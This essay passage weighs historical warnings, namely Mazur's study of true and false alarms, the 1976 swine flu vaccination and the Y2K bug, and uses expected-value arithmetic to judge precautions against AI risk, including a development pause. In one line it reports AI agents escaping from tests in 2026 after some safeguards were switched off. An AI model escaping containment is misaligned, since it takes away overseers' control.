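In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised the classification when Hansen and other colleagues first published the count. He argued that they had labelled many very uncertain risks "real", for example by treating deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Researchers using criteria like these could mistake false alarms for real risks. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

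Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, had a better sample for this purpose. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, published by Resources, describes how he assessed 31 public controversies over health and technology from 1948 to 1971. Another researcher had selected them by 1977, when the outcomes of many were still unknown. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (about 42%) mistaken.

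He also looked for early signs that distinguished true warnings from false ones. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government official or a campaign group. There were exceptions, such as Rachel Carson's attack on the pesticide DDT, which she wrote as a journalist. Warnings were also more often true when they appeared on their own rather than among many other health scares. The amount of news coverage made no difference.

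The best-known warnings about AI do not look especially strong by these signs. Many have been open letters, essays and resignations, and a cluster of them came in September 2026. Reports of what AI systems did in tests are closer to ordinary research and deserve more weight. But Mazur's cases were mostly about chemicals, drugs and radiation, so nobody knows how well his signs work for AI.

The 1976 swine flu case shows the harm a false alarm can do. After a new strain infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey, killing one, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease. By then they had reports of 107 cases of the disease and six deaths. A member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine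 and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never really discussed the idea at its full meeting.

### The millennium bug

The swine flu alarm was clearly false because the epidemic appeared nowhere in the world, even where nobody had been vaccinated. The millennium bug, or Y2K, is much harder to judge. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of failures in banks, power stations and hospitals. By a common estimate, governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

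Little went wrong when the year 2000 began, but that doesn't show whether the Y2K warning was a false alarm, because successful repairs would have had the same result. Many people concluded that it was one, and Bayesian Investor notes that *Warnings* includes Y2K among its failed warnings.

A better test is to compare places that prepared heavily with places that did little. Italy and Russia started late on the Year 2000 computer problem and spent far less than the United States, yet had few serious problems. This suggests some of the American spending was unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect, because countries that relied less on computers had less to lose, and late starters could use software that others had already fixed.

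Individual machines provide clearer evidence that the bug was real. Programmers found and corrected a great many date errors, and some that they missed did harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Predictions of social collapse were probably exaggerated, though, and how much of the $300 billion was well spent is still disputed.

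People may one day have the same argument about AI. If companies adopt strict safeguards and no catastrophe follows, some will say the safeguards worked and others that they were never needed. People had switched off some of the safeguards on the AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026, so those cases, like the Sheffield computer, give some idea of what happens without precautions.

### When is a 5% chance enough?

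Someone who cannot tell whether a warning is true can still work out whether to act on it. A precaution is worth its cost, on average, if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of the disaster, *r* is the share of that risk the precaution would remove, *L* is the loss if the disaster happens and *C* is the cost of the precaution.

Suppose engineers think there is a 5% chance that a dam will burst and cause $2 billion of damage. The town below it has three options:

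| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Expected saving | Worth it if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sirens | $2 million | 10% | $10 million | 1% |
| Repairing the dam | $40 million | 80% | $80 million | 2.5% |
| Moving the town | $300 million | 100% | $100 million | 15% |

If the dam has a 5% chance of bursting when left alone, the town should repair it but stay where it is. The repair is sensible even though the engineers are probably wrong that the dam will burst without it. A warning that will probably prove wrong can therefore still justify some precautions, though not every remedy proposed.

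The same method works for AI, counting lives instead of dollars. Suppose a one-year pause in developing the most advanced systems would cause four million deaths by delaying new medicines. With eight billion people alive, the pause would on average prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.05 percentage points (4 million ÷ 8 billion). A pause that removed a tenth of the risk would therefore be worthwhile if the risk were above 0.5%. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% in 2023 is well above that threshold, while the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% in 2022 is slightly below it.

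The usual objection, similar to Don Howard's, is that this reasoning can justify anything. If *L* is large enough, *p* hardly matters. Someone who counts 10 million billion possible future people could argue that lowering the risk by one in a billion is worth 10 million lives, and then demand almost any sacrifice to prevent almost any imagined disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward.

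The objection is strong against tiny probabilities that nobody can support with evidence. For every story in which a pause prevents extinction, someone can invent another in which it causes extinction, perhaps by delaying a cure for a future plague, and nobody can tell which is more likely. The objection is much weaker against a figure like 5%. American homes have well under a 1% chance of a serious fire each year, and nobody thinks insuring them is fanatical. The pause example also included only people alive today, so it did not depend on an astronomical number of future lives.

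The 5% is still the median of many guesses, so it matters how wrong it could be without changing the decision. The town should repair its dam unless the engineers' estimate is at least double the true figure. On the assumptions above, a pause would still be justified if researchers had overestimated the risk almost tenfold. That conclusion depends far more on the assumption that a pause would remove a tenth of the risk. If a pause only gave the lead to a less careful developer, it would remove none of the risk and would not be justified even if the chance of extinction were 50%.
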